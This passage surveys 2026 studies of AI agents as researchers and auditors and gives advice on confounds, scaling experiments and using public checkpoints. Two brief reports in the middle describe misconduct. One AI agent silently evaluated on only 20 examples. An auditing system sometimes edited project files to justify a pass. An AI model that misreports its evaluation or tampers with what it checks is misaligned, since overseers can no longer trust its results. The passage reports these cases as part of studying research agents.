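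*WhatWorkedBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can work out interactions, in a setting much like the running example. An agent sees a small program's score with all four options off and its score with all four on, like A and B. It can then choose 8 of the other 14 combinations to measure, and must predict the scores of all 16. In 18 attempts, the DeepSeek Flash model found the best combination seven times but predicted every effect accurately only once. Finding the best combination is therefore weak evidence that an agent knows what each option does. In 20 of the 30 datasets, at least one option clearly helped in some combinations and clearly hurt in others, so testing that option in only one combination could give the wrong sign for its effect.

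Agents can use good controls. *EurekaBench* (2026) describes agents holding a competing factor fixed to rule out an explanation. In one simulated circuit of four cells, an agent kept the receiving cell's voltage equal in two conditions to within a ten-thousandth of a millivolt. The paper's examples are selected, so they don't show how often agents use such controls.

The results on open-ended research were poor. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days and $3,000 in model credits to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents handled nearly all the engineering, but they dropped promising hypotheses after small, underpowered tests and left more than half of the credits unspent. The original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. In one project, the agent eventually tested a rival method with an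 identical training budget, and the result overturned the agent's main claim. Running that comparison earlier could have avoided much of the work.

Agents have done better as auditors. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system that reads an interpretability study, reruns its code and fills in a checklist. They tested it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by human researchers:

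| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Problems found by human reviewers that the system also found | 67 of 87 |
| Further problems that only the system found | 51 |
| Projects with at least one reproducibility failure | Over 90% |
| Projects without adequate error bars or significance tests | 80% (all 20 by agents, 4 of 10 by humans) |
| Time per project | About half an hour to an hour, against an average of 2.2 hours for humans |

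The system found one problem only because it reran the code. An AI agent had evaluated its result on just the first 20 examples without saying so, and reported a correlation of 0.66. On the full set, the correlation was 0.72. When Bai and colleagues stopped the system from running code, its agreement with human reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%.

The 51 extra problems may not all be real. The system ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, and its judgments of what counts as redundant code often differed from the reviewers'. In early tests, it also sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to those files.

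The checklist covers error bars, effect sizes and whether the code matches the plan, but it has no item on whether the compared conditions differ in more than one way. A confounded experiment can reproduce perfectly, so a reader still has to list the differences between conditions. Missing records also make an audit harder. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

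### From small models to large ones

A clean toy-model result supports a causal claim about networks like the ones tested and provides a prediction for larger models. Biderman and colleagues observe that AI researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely predict a model's behaviour before training it. Writing down the predicted direction and rough size of the effect before testing a larger model makes that test more informative.

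Adding a second task is usually the test that takes the least compute, because the researcher needs to repeat only the decisive comparison. Four cells with three seeds each would take 12 runs. If more classes help on handwritten characters but not on sequences of random vectors, the effect may depend on something particular to images.

The next step is to test larger networks. The procedure should stay the same, because a change in procedure can look like an effect of size, as Ootani's retest showed. The learning rate still needs retuning at each size. Testing at least three sizes helps show whether an effect is shrinking, since two can't distinguish a trend from a single odd result.

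*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) sets out a similar sequence for theories about what transformers can compute. It trains four-layer networks on a task at increasing input lengths, then tests whether networks trained on short inputs can handle longer ones, and finally gives the task to pretrained language models. The last step changes the model size, the training data and the way the task is posed together. If a prediction held in the small networks but failed in the pretrained models, we couldn't tell which change was responsible.

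Saved checkpoints of public models let researchers test predictions without training anything. If induction heads follow a pure copying rule, they should handle rare tokens as well as common ones. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Pythia language models with patterns of random tokens, which were unlikely to be in the training data. The models continued the patterns, so they were not just repeating memorised text, but they did worse when the patterns used rarer tokens.

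Across the checkpoints, ICL also improved gradually on complex tasks and abruptly on easy ones. Niu and colleagues caution that the improvement on easy tasks may look abrupt only because the checkpoints are far apart.

Public models can't replace a controlled experiment, because nobody can change one property of their training data after they've been trained. The Pythia models of different sizes share their training data but differ in several aspects of their architecture, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of width or head count.

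Early checkpoints of a large model may be a better guide to its final behaviour than a smaller model is. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's partly trained checkpoints were better predictors of what it would finally memorise than smaller, fully trained models were. A researcher who can't afford a complete large run might therefore learn more from the first part of one than from another small network.
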